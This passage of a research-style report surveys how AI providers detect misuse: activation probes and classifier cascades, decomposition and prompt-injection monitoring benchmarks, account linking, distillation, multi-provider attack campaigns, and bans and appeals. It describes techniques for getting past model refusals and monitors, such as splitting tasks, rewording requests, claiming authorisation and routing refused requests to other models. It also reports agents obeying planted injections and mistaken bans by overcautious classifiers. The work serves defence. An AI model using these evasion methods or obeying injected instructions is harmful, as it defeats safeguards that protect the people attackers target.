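Moving the thresholds further apart sends more inputs to the language model, which takes more compute. Inputs that score τ₂ or higher get no second check, so τ₂ has to be high enough that harmless inputs rarely reach it.

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and tested them on inputs that deliberately differed from the training data. The harmless tests included about 33,000 ordinary short prompts, questions about computer security, and programming requests padded with code to more than 900,000 tokens on average. The attacks were short, hidden in long code, spread over several turns, combined with known jailbreaks, or rewritten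 by Gemini 2.5 Pro as part of a story. The story attacks counted only if Gemini's answer was harmful.

The table compares three monitors: the averaging probe, the probe that the researchers selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions. The selected probe uses sliding windows of ten tokens and weights some tokens more than others.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
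|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
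| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Because of dilution, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks on long inputs. The sliding windows fixed this without training on long inputs, which the researchers found multiplied the resources needed for training by 22.

Kramár and colleagues' best probes are comparable to Flash on overall error, as they report, but this measure weights a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable when nearly all traffic is harmless, but the overall error doesn't show that the selected probe missed about twice as many story attacks and multi-turn attacks as Flash. At these thresholds, neither detector would be accurate enough to alert analysts by itself, because on 10 million ordinary prompts the probe would produce about 70,000 false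 flags and Flash about 30,000.

The two detectors differ much more in cost than in accuracy. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. A cascade that used Flash about 8% of the time had a lower overall error than either detector alone, and the researchers report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

However, the confidence intervals are wide and most of the cascades' intervals overlap, so it isn't certain that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. Part of the uncertainty arises because a probe's accuracy depends on the random numbers that training starts from. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, but another 100 runs might have produced a better or worse one. They can be confident that the new designs beat the averaging probe, but they can't be confident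 about which new design is best.

Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. In an early experiment, they gave an attacking model ten turns to get past both the monitor and Gemini's refusals, and told it after each turn which of the two had stopped it. It did no better than if it had repeated its first turn ten times. The feedback therefore helped it little, and the skilled people who broke the defences in Nasr and colleagues' tests would probably do better. The probes also process only what users send, so they can't detect harmful replies. Google has nonetheless used the findings to put probes into its public Gemini products, where they can at least catch less determined attackers using little compute.

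### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system, the successor to the classifiers that outside testers attacked for thousands of hours, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It monitors the reply as well as the prompt:

1. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the exchange. The system smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't set it off.
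2. If the score passes a threshold, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, trained as an exchange classifier, reads the exchange.
3. The system adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

In this cascade, the probe can't refuse anything on its own, so it can flag generously. In December 2025, the system ran on real traffic without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

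Cunningham and colleagues developed the system in steps and paid red-teamers to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
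| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute, which fell by a factor of about 40 between the exchange classifier and the final system. The refusal rate is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, but their own version of that older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

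A refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in 10 million exchanges. If only 100 of those exchanges were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. A provider can accept that error rate when a mistake means one missing answer, but the refusals would be a terrible basis for banning people.

In the final round, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The rate of 0.005 discoveries per 1,000 attempts is the lowest in the table, but it comes from a single discovery. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the reward structure between rounds, which makes the rounds harder to compare.

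The result for the third system in the table is another reason for caution. Paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for it either, but experts working outside the reward programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did, and that combining them stopped more attacks. They tested this on about 7,000 exchanges collected in earlier red teaming, so the result doesn't show how well the combination would work against new attacks. Karne found much less benefit from combining monitors. When every option had to stay within the same 1% false positive rate, flagging every request that either of two monitors flagged never beat the best single monitor, and averaging their scores beat it for only one of 21 pairs. The results may differ because Cunningham and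 colleagues trained both detectors for one subject and gave them access to the reply, while Karne's monitors covered many subjects and received only the request.

### Reworded requests

Probes appeal partly because a model's activations might reveal harmful intent that the wording hides. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open models with 38 detectors that read activations. Their 2,248 test requests were reworded to be misleading. Some harmful requests used slang or gave a respectable justification, while some harmless ones contained violent words, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

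A detector can catch more attacks by flagging more requests, so the researchers compared all the detectors at the same false positive rate, which they took from each model's refusals. A typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32.1% of the harmful ones. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused, then counted the harmful ones it caught.

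The detectors in the table were trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, except for Llama Guard 3, a ready-made text classifier from Meta. The probes read the activations at the end of the user's request. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, much smaller model produces to represent the meaning of a text.

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
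| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 23.9% |
| Latent Guard, a published monitor | Activations | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | Text | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | Text | 34.9% |
| Small neural network probe | Activations | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 39.5% |

All of these detectors were nearly perfect on requests similar to the training data, and the probes were slightly ahead of the classifiers trained on the same text. On the reworded requests, the probes only matched the embedding classifiers and did about as well as checking whether the model refused.

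Latent Guard did better when it read the activations just before the model began its reply, catching 44% of the harmful requests. But its score at that point followed the model's own decision. When two models disagreed about whether to refuse a request, the score for each tended to match what that model did, so a monitor like this can't be relied on to catch a request that the model is entirely willing to answer.

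Some of the improvement also came from the researchers counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused without using the stock phrases.

The one clear advantage of probes was in recognising harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification. With 2,000 examples of each kind, a linear probe did this better than the embedding classifier in all 15 models. Probes could also learn to ignore alarming words in harmless requests, but with the threshold set for that purpose, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

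Mishra and colleagues tested probes that read a single position in the text, while Google's and Anthropic's probes combine scores from many, so the results don't show that the companies' probes fail. *Before the Last Token* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. It found that probes reading only the final token caught over 99% of the harmful requests in one standard dataset, but missed many requests from another once a jailbreak template surrounded them. The 4.5% false positive rate is also far too high for a production system. A probe that only matches a text classifier is still useful as the first stage of a cascade, because it adds almost no compute. The findings mainly weaken the claim that a probe provides an independent check on the model.

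Karne found a related weakness in text classifiers as well as probes. The study used 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. The open model Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. The monitors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, also became less likely to flag a request as its wording softened. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one, the best monitor missed 153 and the worst missed 321. Two probes missed 259 and 270.

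Flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway is useful for threat detection, even though it blocks no harmful answers, because someone who bluntly asks for help with a crime may try a subtler request next. Training also helps monitors catch subtler requests. After Karne trained a text classifier on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, its recall on harmful requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 89%.

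Better training can't solve every case. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) had language models generate pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading a malicious program and analysing it, and reviewed every pair by hand. Probes trained on ordinary examples caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the main set of 70 pairs, but also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. Probes trained on such pairs learned to separate the two kinds, because the requests in each pair were for different things. But if a penetration tester and a burglar type exactly the same words, a model with no other information about them computes the same activations for both, so a detector that reads only the exchange can't tell them apart.

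## Detecting misuse across messages, accounts and services

A provider that tracks more than one exchange can catch misuse that looks harmless in any single one. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may send the same request, but their later requests will probably differ. The tester might go on to write a report for the client, while the hacker might ask what stolen customer records are worth.

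### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines the attack as a sequence of requests that together are enough to achieve a harmful goal, although no single request is enough on its own.

Suppose someone wants to steal passwords from a company's staff. They ask an AI model for a summary of how the company is organised, then for a polite reminder about a software update, and then for a web page with a login form. A detector that checks one request at a time will miss any attack made up entirely of requests that look harmless on their own. It could catch this one only by flagging login forms in general, which would block many honest web designers.

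Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study of attackers' prompt logs, found that some real attackers split up risky work, although many got help simply by claiming to own the computers they were attacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, the attackers who split up work spread the pieces over separate sessions and files. The clearest example was a toolkit called Hephaestus, which had more than a dozen agents with different roles and 15 numbered playbooks. The toolkit itself split up the work, and no single agent had the full objective.

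Sometimes the missing context is on a computer the provider can't see. In September 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware it calls HONESTCUE, which sends a fixed prompt to Gemini and uses the code it gets back to download and run more malware. Google's analysts say the prompt isn't malicious in itself, and that anyone who saw it without the context would be unlikely to think it was. The analysts had the context because they had samples of the malware.

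### The harm window

The obvious remedy for decomposition is to let the monitor read the whole conversation. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a test of how well this works for agents. They built about 6,200 transcripts of an agent interacting with a user and with tools such as email. The transcripts cover both decomposition attacks and prompt injection, which researchers usually study separately.

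For the decomposition attacks, the researchers took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from an earlier dataset. Its makers had already split each harmful task into three to 13 requests, with a median of seven. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, played the agent and simulated the tools' responses. The researchers made a harder version of the 582 attacks by mixing in harmless requests. They also made 1,644 transcripts that begin like one of the attacks but end with the agent refusing.

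For prompt injection, they took recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark and cut them off where the agent reads the planted text. Gemma then wrote up to three endings for each. In one, the agent obeys the injection and finishes the user's task. In another, it obeys the injection and abandons the task. In the last, which counts as harmless, it refuses the injection and finishes the task. This produced 2,828 transcripts.

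Most earlier tests asked whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation. Pramod and colleagues also asked when, because an alarm is of little use once stolen data has left the building. An alarm at the very start is not much better, since it interrupts work that may never become harmful. They therefore defined a harm window

W = [E, O_exec]

where E is the message in which the agent first commits to anything harmful, and O_exec is the step that carries out the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the window.

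In the phishing example, the agent drafts an email at message 14 to trick people into giving up their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. The agent logs in with the passwords it receives, decides at message 67 to mail the stolen data to the attacker, and does so at message 68. The window for flagging the attack runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 1 would be far too early and one at message 71 would come after the theft.

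The start of the window is partly a matter of judgement. A monitor that flagged the draft phishing email at message 14 would get no credit, even though many providers would want to stop the agent at that point.

### Judging what the agent does

Pramod and colleagues tried 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were language models with different written instructions, and three were ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows four of the 14, with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the same measure as AUROC in the previous section, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The other columns show results when each monitor can flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

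| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Flagged | Flagged in the window | Injection: AUC | Flagged | Flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message; its action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation; what the tasks add up to | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | None within the 10% limit | None within the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation; the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
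| Quotations picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that read everything and judged what the tasks would accomplish together recognised decomposition attacks best, but its AUC on injections was 0.52, close to chance. When instructed to judge the agent's current action, the same monitor did almost as well on decomposition attacks and nearly perfectly on injections.

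The reason is probably that the harmless injection transcripts contain the same malicious text as the harmful ones. In both, somebody has planted an instruction to steal something, and only the agent's response differs. A monitor that looks for harmful content therefore finds it in both. Even at its strictest setting, this monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts.

The 0.52 therefore depends on counting an ignored injection as harmless. An investigator might well want to know about it, because somebody sent the malicious email. But a monitor that stops the agent whenever such an email arrives would let anyone shut the agent down by sending one.

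The monitor in the first row of the table read a single message and caught 78% of the decomposition attacks, which seems to contradict the claim that reading one message at a time can't catch them. But it read the agent's messages instead of the user's, and the agent in these transcripts eventually does something plainly harmful, such as mailing out stolen passwords. The attacks were not perfect by the formal definition. An attacker who used the agent only for the harmless pieces and sent the passwords himself would leave no such message.

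### Early alarms

Every monitor was poor at flagging decomposition attacks at the right time. The best flagged 50% of them in the window, and even that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the threshold that did best on the test data. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered Gemma's timing results by about 12 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and many came on preparatory steps that did no harm by themselves. Some were only slightly early. The monitor that scored 17% also checks the user's messages, so it often flagged a request just before the agent acted on it. With a grace period of four messages before the window, the scores of the five monitors examined rose by 14 to 27 points.

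An early flag still stops a real attack, so the low timing scores matter less to a provider that mainly wants to prevent harm. The results on refusals are more troubling. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts with most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. But the user did, and an investigator might want to know about someone whose request for a phishing campaign was just refused. A flag that would be a mistake if it blocked the conversation can therefore still be useful for listing accounts to investigate.

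One model wrote all the transcripts, so real agents and attackers may look different. Language models also labelled where each harm window starts, and when a second model labelled 40 transcripts, it picked exactly the same message as the first in only 67.5% of them. Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark don't show that a monitor can withstand a deliberate adversary. The 10% limit on false flags is far too high for live traffic.

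More history doesn't always help either. The monitor in the last row of the table first picks out suspicious passages, then scores only those, an approach based on an earlier finding that monitors often do better when given less information. Pramod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. The only monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs, while those that were just given more of the history missed it.

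### Adding up evidence on an account

Each transcript in the Oxford benchmark contains the entire attack, but an attacker can also open a new conversation for each piece. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time will miss this, so the provider also needs a running record for each account.

Such a record can make weak evidence useful. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of a harmless user's messages and 3% of an attacker's, and each flag is independent of the others. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack. But over 1,000 messages, the harmless user collects about 10 flags and the attacker about 30. If the provider investigates every account with more than 20 flags, it will investigate about 97% of such attackers and about 0.2% of harmless users.

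This is too optimistic, because harmless users aren't all alike. The monitor may well flag 3% of a security tester's messages too, and adding up more messages would make the provider more confident in wrongly judging the tester to be harmful.

The attacker can also spread the 1,000 messages over 100 accounts. Each account then sends ten messages and has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 10% for a harmless account that sends ten, so no account stands out. To recover the combined evidence, the provider has to work out that the 100 accounts belong together.

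A provider can look for connected accounts by checking whether they share a network address, a device or a payment card. Timing can also suggest a connection, for instance if one account always starts up when another reaches its usage limit. Wording can too, if dozens of supposedly unconnected people send prompts with the same odd phrase.

Any one of these signals will match many unrelated accounts by chance, because there are so many pairs to compare. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. A signal that matches only one in a million unrelated pairs would still link about 500,000 of them. Requiring a second, independent signal that matches one unrelated pair in 10,000 would cut this to about 50.

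The signals that link accounts are rarely independent. People who work in the same office share a network, a company card and working hours, and they may ask similar questions because they do similar jobs. A reseller creates the opposite problem by mixing traffic from honest customers and attackers. A link between accounts is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but usually not enough to justify a ban.

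### Grouping similar conversations

A provider can also group conversations by what people are doing in them. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, does this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings. A model describes each group, so analysts can learn about patterns of use without reading the conversations. To protect privacy further, Clio drops groups that are too small.

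Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. The accounts' prompts had a similar structure, and the pattern across them broke the company's rules even though no individual conversation did.

Clustering works best on attackers who repeat themselves. An attacker who does one unusual thing may fall into a group too small to keep under the rule that protects individuals' privacy, or may end up in a large group of ordinary users with similar questions.

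Providers publish little about their current methods, presumably because attackers would read about them too. When Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025, it said it had expanded its detection and was working on new ways to find "large-scale, distributed attacks", but it did not describe these methods.

### What investigators add

Once software has found a suspicious account or group, a person usually has to work out what is going on. Anthropic's investigators found several criminals who seemed unconnected. After comparing their methods and aims, the investigators concluded that they were part of one operation, which Anthropic linked to the data thieves ShinyHunters. The criminals used different tools and workflows, so matching payment cards or prompts might well have missed the connection. But the conclusion depends more on judgement than such a match would,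 because unconnected criminals can copy each other's methods.

Investigators can also compare what someone asks a model with what they do elsewhere. An attacker whom Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the attacker target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign against Ukraine and the defence industry. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, asked Gemini about jobs and salaries at security and defence companies. Real recruiters ask the same questions, so Google could distinguish the group from them only because it knew who was asking.

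The account's owner may not be the attacker, though. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who ran his attacks through copies of Claude Code stolen from other people, including a software developer. If Anthropic had looked up the developer's account, it would have found a real programmer with a history of legitimate work, and a ban would have punished the wrong person. A sudden change in the account's activity would have been a better clue than anything about its owner.

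The attacker was careless in other ways, once asking Claude to help with his CV, which included his full name, location and education. But researchers at OALABS, not the AI companies, pieced the case together from more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker had put his agents on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner found them, copied the attacker's files and passed them on.

Stolen access to an AI service can last for weeks. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks. During that time, they broke into a French retail chain, and they used the key to keep building their own shop for stolen card details.

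### Distillation campaigns

Each query in a distillation attack can look like an ordinary customer's question, so defenders can detect the attack only from the volume and pattern of the queries.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning. Gemini usually shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which would be valuable for training another model. The prompts told Gemini to write its thinking in the same language as the user's question. One such prompt might come from someone who wants to follow the reasoning in Korean. Google's analysts concluded from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across many kinds of task.

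Google could not have identified the attack from the number of prompts alone. A shop that uses Gemini to answer its customers might also send 100,000 prompts in a week, but most would be about deliveries and refunds. Someone who wants to train a general model needs questions about nearly everything, but so does a university group testing Gemini on a large benchmark. An attacker can also hide the volume by splitting 100,000 prompts across 1,000 accounts, so that each sends only 100.

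Google says its systems recognised this attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It also says it has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. These defences sound useful when the provider is unsure about a user and doesn't want to ban a possible customer, but Google gives no figures for how well they work.

Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "industrial-scale" campaigns against Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). OpenAI had already complained to American legislators about DeepSeek, which it said was using new methods to disguise its activity.

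Identifying who ran a campaign takes more evidence than detecting it. A large number of systematic questions shows that somebody is collecting answers, but not who will train on them. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the traffic. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all of them, replied that Anthropic had itself stolen training data. Even if true, this wouldn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

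Distillation may also get past safeguards that stop other attackers. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation. These models have strong protections against harmful cyber requests, but collecting answers about algebra or contract law would not trigger them.

### Attacks that use several companies' models

An attacker can also split a task between providers, in which case even a perfect record of every account at one company would show only part of the task. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* acknowledges that the company can see only how people use Claude.

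A break-in at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 shows how little of an attack each AI company may see. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the security company Gambit found that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking. The attackers then wrote a program that passed data from 305 servers through OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce 2,597 reports, which they gave to Claude. The requests to OpenAI were for document analysis, which accountants and lawyers ask for every day. Claude's replies included objections to some requests and demands for proof of authorisation, so Anthropic at least had a reason to be suspicious.

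Tools for switching between providers are easy to get. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, found attackers in Latin America running their own copies of NextChat, a chat program that can connect to commercial models.

The most elaborate case so far involves CyberCartel, a criminal group active since at least 2012. On 21 October 2026, Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, published an investigation based on evidence from the group's systems. It describes a system called CARLIY0S that used several AI models to attack banks and payment companies in Latin America.

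CyberCartel previously relied on manual work and fixed scripts. It built the new system on PentAGI, a free program for automated penetration testing, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report on the investigation, *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*. Agents based on Claude, xAI's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi gathered information about targets and chose attack methods. Another Claude model, which the group ran through the programming application Cursor, coordinated the work. The group described its requests as academic research, authorised penetration tests or internal security checks.

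CyberCartel had also planned for refusals. If Claude or another model refused a request, the system sent it to Kimi. If Kimi refused too, the system stopped using AI for that step and ran attack code that the group had written in advance.

Anthropic might therefore have seen a user who asked for something doubtful, was refused and gave up, which would look like a successful safeguard in its statistics. Moonshot would have received the request without knowing that another company's model had just refused it. When the system fell back on its own code, no AI company had anything to detect.

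The size of the damage is uncertain because Straiker has not said how many of its 400 targets the group got into, or how much money it took. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports in its headline that the group stole passwords and other details from over 400 institutions, but that figure is the number of targets. A copy of the group's database from 24 September held 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers. It also listed more than 200 security flaws in the targets' systems and six backdoors.

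The news site The Information looked at sensitive records stolen from one institution, which supports the claim that the thefts were real but doesn't show how much the models contributed. Straiker, which sells protection against attacks like these, has withheld the names of the banks, so nobody can ask them to confirm its account. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) cautions that the scale of the damage and the accusations about who was responsible need independent confirmation.

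Straiker reported its findings to the providers. Anthropic revoked a compromised credential that the group had used to reach Claude, though the group could still steal another. xAI was examining the activity. Tom's Hardware reported that Straiker was still trying to contact Moonshot, whose models the system used when the others refused.

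## What follows a detection

A provider that finds misuse can respond in many ways, such as revoking a stolen credential, as Anthropic did in the CyberCartel case. The table lists the main responses, roughly in order of severity. Providers publish few of their thresholds for acting, so the middle column gives the evidence that each response would reasonably need.

| Response | Evidence it needs | What a mistake costs |
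|---|---|---|
| Refuse (the model declines) | The request looks harmful | One answer |
| Block (a separate system stops the exchange) | A monitor's score passes a threshold | One answer, or a half-finished task if the model is an agent |
| Limit the account | Repeated flags, or a very dangerous subject | Slower work or a weaker model |
| Demand verification | Risky requests that could have an honest purpose | Delay, and the exclusion of honest people who can't prove who they are |
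| Ban | A pattern across the account, preferably with evidence from elsewhere | Lost work, money and chat history |
| Warn victims | Signs that a particular person or organisation is a target | A false alarm, or an attacker who learns of the investigation |
| Share with other companies | Details the other company can check for itself | An innocent person may lose several accounts |
| Refer to the authorities | Signs of a serious crime or of danger to someone | A police investigation of an innocent person |

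A provider can refuse or block a request on fairly weak evidence, but the same evidence would be a poor reason for banning an account. OpenAI says that much of the threat activity it finds is in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case where the company had that context when it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. The accounts' activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to security companies, and at least one of the email addresses used to sign up had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

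Warning a victim can take less evidence than banning a user, because the provider needs to know who is in danger but not who the attacker is. After the ShinyHunters thefts, Anthropic contacted victims as well as governments and other companies.

Sharing information helps because each company sees only part of an operation. A tip from an industry partner led OpenAI to accounts with apparent links to North Korean hackers, and a tip from WhatsApp led it to a scam network in Cambodia. But if the company receiving a tip treats it as independent evidence, it can repeat the first company's mistake and wrongly ban the same person.

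Claims can also become stronger as people repeat them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the Cambodian network may have interacted with hundreds of targets. Conversations mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, which appears to cover the same operation, reports evidence of "hundreds" of victims losing "thousands of dollars".

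OpenAI gave its findings to the authorities. Some of the network's conversations mentioned detention, escape attempts and fear of prosecution, which fits public reports of gangs that force trafficked people to work in scam compounds. If police treat every account holder as a fraudster, they might arrest trafficking victims who need rescuing.

### A ban for "cyber abuse"

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who goes by log4j. About two days earlier, the researcher had posted about taking full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. According to the Vietnamese news site CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan* (2026), OpenAI's email gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason, didn't say what the researcher had done, and included an appeal button. The researcher says the ban cost them about $500.

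The researcher admits using OpenAI's tools for reverse engineering (taking finished software apart to learn how it works) but denies using them to find or exploit security flaws. Reverse engineering is another dual-use activity. Defenders use it to analyse malware, owners use it to remove advertisements from their devices, and attackers use it to look for security flaws. In Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, the researcher blames a primitive classifier. This explanation is plausible because a television's code looks much the same whether the person studying it owns the television or plans to attack other people's.

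As of 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the ban, according to Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese site. The post announcing the ban didn't mention the television, so linking the ban to the television is a guess. Cybernews' *Samsung accused of spying on users and then sharing data* says OpenAI shut down the account "after exposing Samsung", which gets the order of events right but suggests a cause that nobody has established. It is also unclear whether a person reviewed the case or whether the researcher got the account back.

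Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, later wrote that nobody should be banned simply for reverse-engineering a device. He called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. His statement makes a false positive more likely, but it doesn't show what was in this particular account.

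### Appeals

A banned ChatGPT user can appeal through a link in the ban email or a form on OpenAI's website. Banned Gemini users follow the instructions in their notice, and Claude users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Kiến Thức reports that the companies have not published a standard time limit for deciding appeals. It also warns users not to open a new account while they wait, because this may also break the rules.

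Users describe very different experiences with appeals, though nobody has verified their reports. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter whose account was deactivated says they had pasted in the CVs of candidates for offensive security jobs. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter and said it would consider no more requests. Another user said their appeal was rejected in less than an hour, while a third said OpenAI restored their account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals, according to CafeF.

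Anthropic has acknowledged that its filters automatically banned some users by mistake when it tightened its controls on outside programs that imitated its Claude Code tool. A staff member said the company was reversing those bans, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of how many bans are wrong. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. If 20 of the 50 appeal and the reviewer reinstates half of those, the provider will count 10 mistakes, or 1%, when the true figure is 5%. To get a better estimate, it would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those nobody contested.

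A ban notice that gives only a single label makes the ban hard to appeal, since the user has to guess which conversation caused it. But a full explanation would show an attacker what to change next time. A provider could name the general activity, such as reverse engineering, without revealing how it was detected.

### Verified access for defenders

A monitor can't distinguish a penetration tester from an attacker if they type the same words. With verified access, the provider checks who someone is before relaxing the safeguards for them, which gives it evidence from outside the conversation.

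OpenAI has two schemes for cybersecurity defenders, according to CafeF. Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, reduces refusals for verified defenders doing work such as malware analysis. Daybreak gives approved defenders in its upper tier a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own tests, this model completed 95% of advanced security requests, such as chaining several flaws into a working attack, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Applying doesn't guarantee access, and it isn't known whether log4j had applied to either scheme.

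Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*. The program restricts the most advanced security capabilities to organisations in a scheme called Project Glasswing. Some researchers had special access before then. In July, a team from the start-up Hacktron used a version of Claude with relaxed cyber restrictions to help break into OpenAI's internal systems under OpenAI's bug bounty. The model wrote code to exploit a flaw in outdated image-handling software. The team reported the problems, OpenAI fixed them within 14 hours, and the researchers received $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

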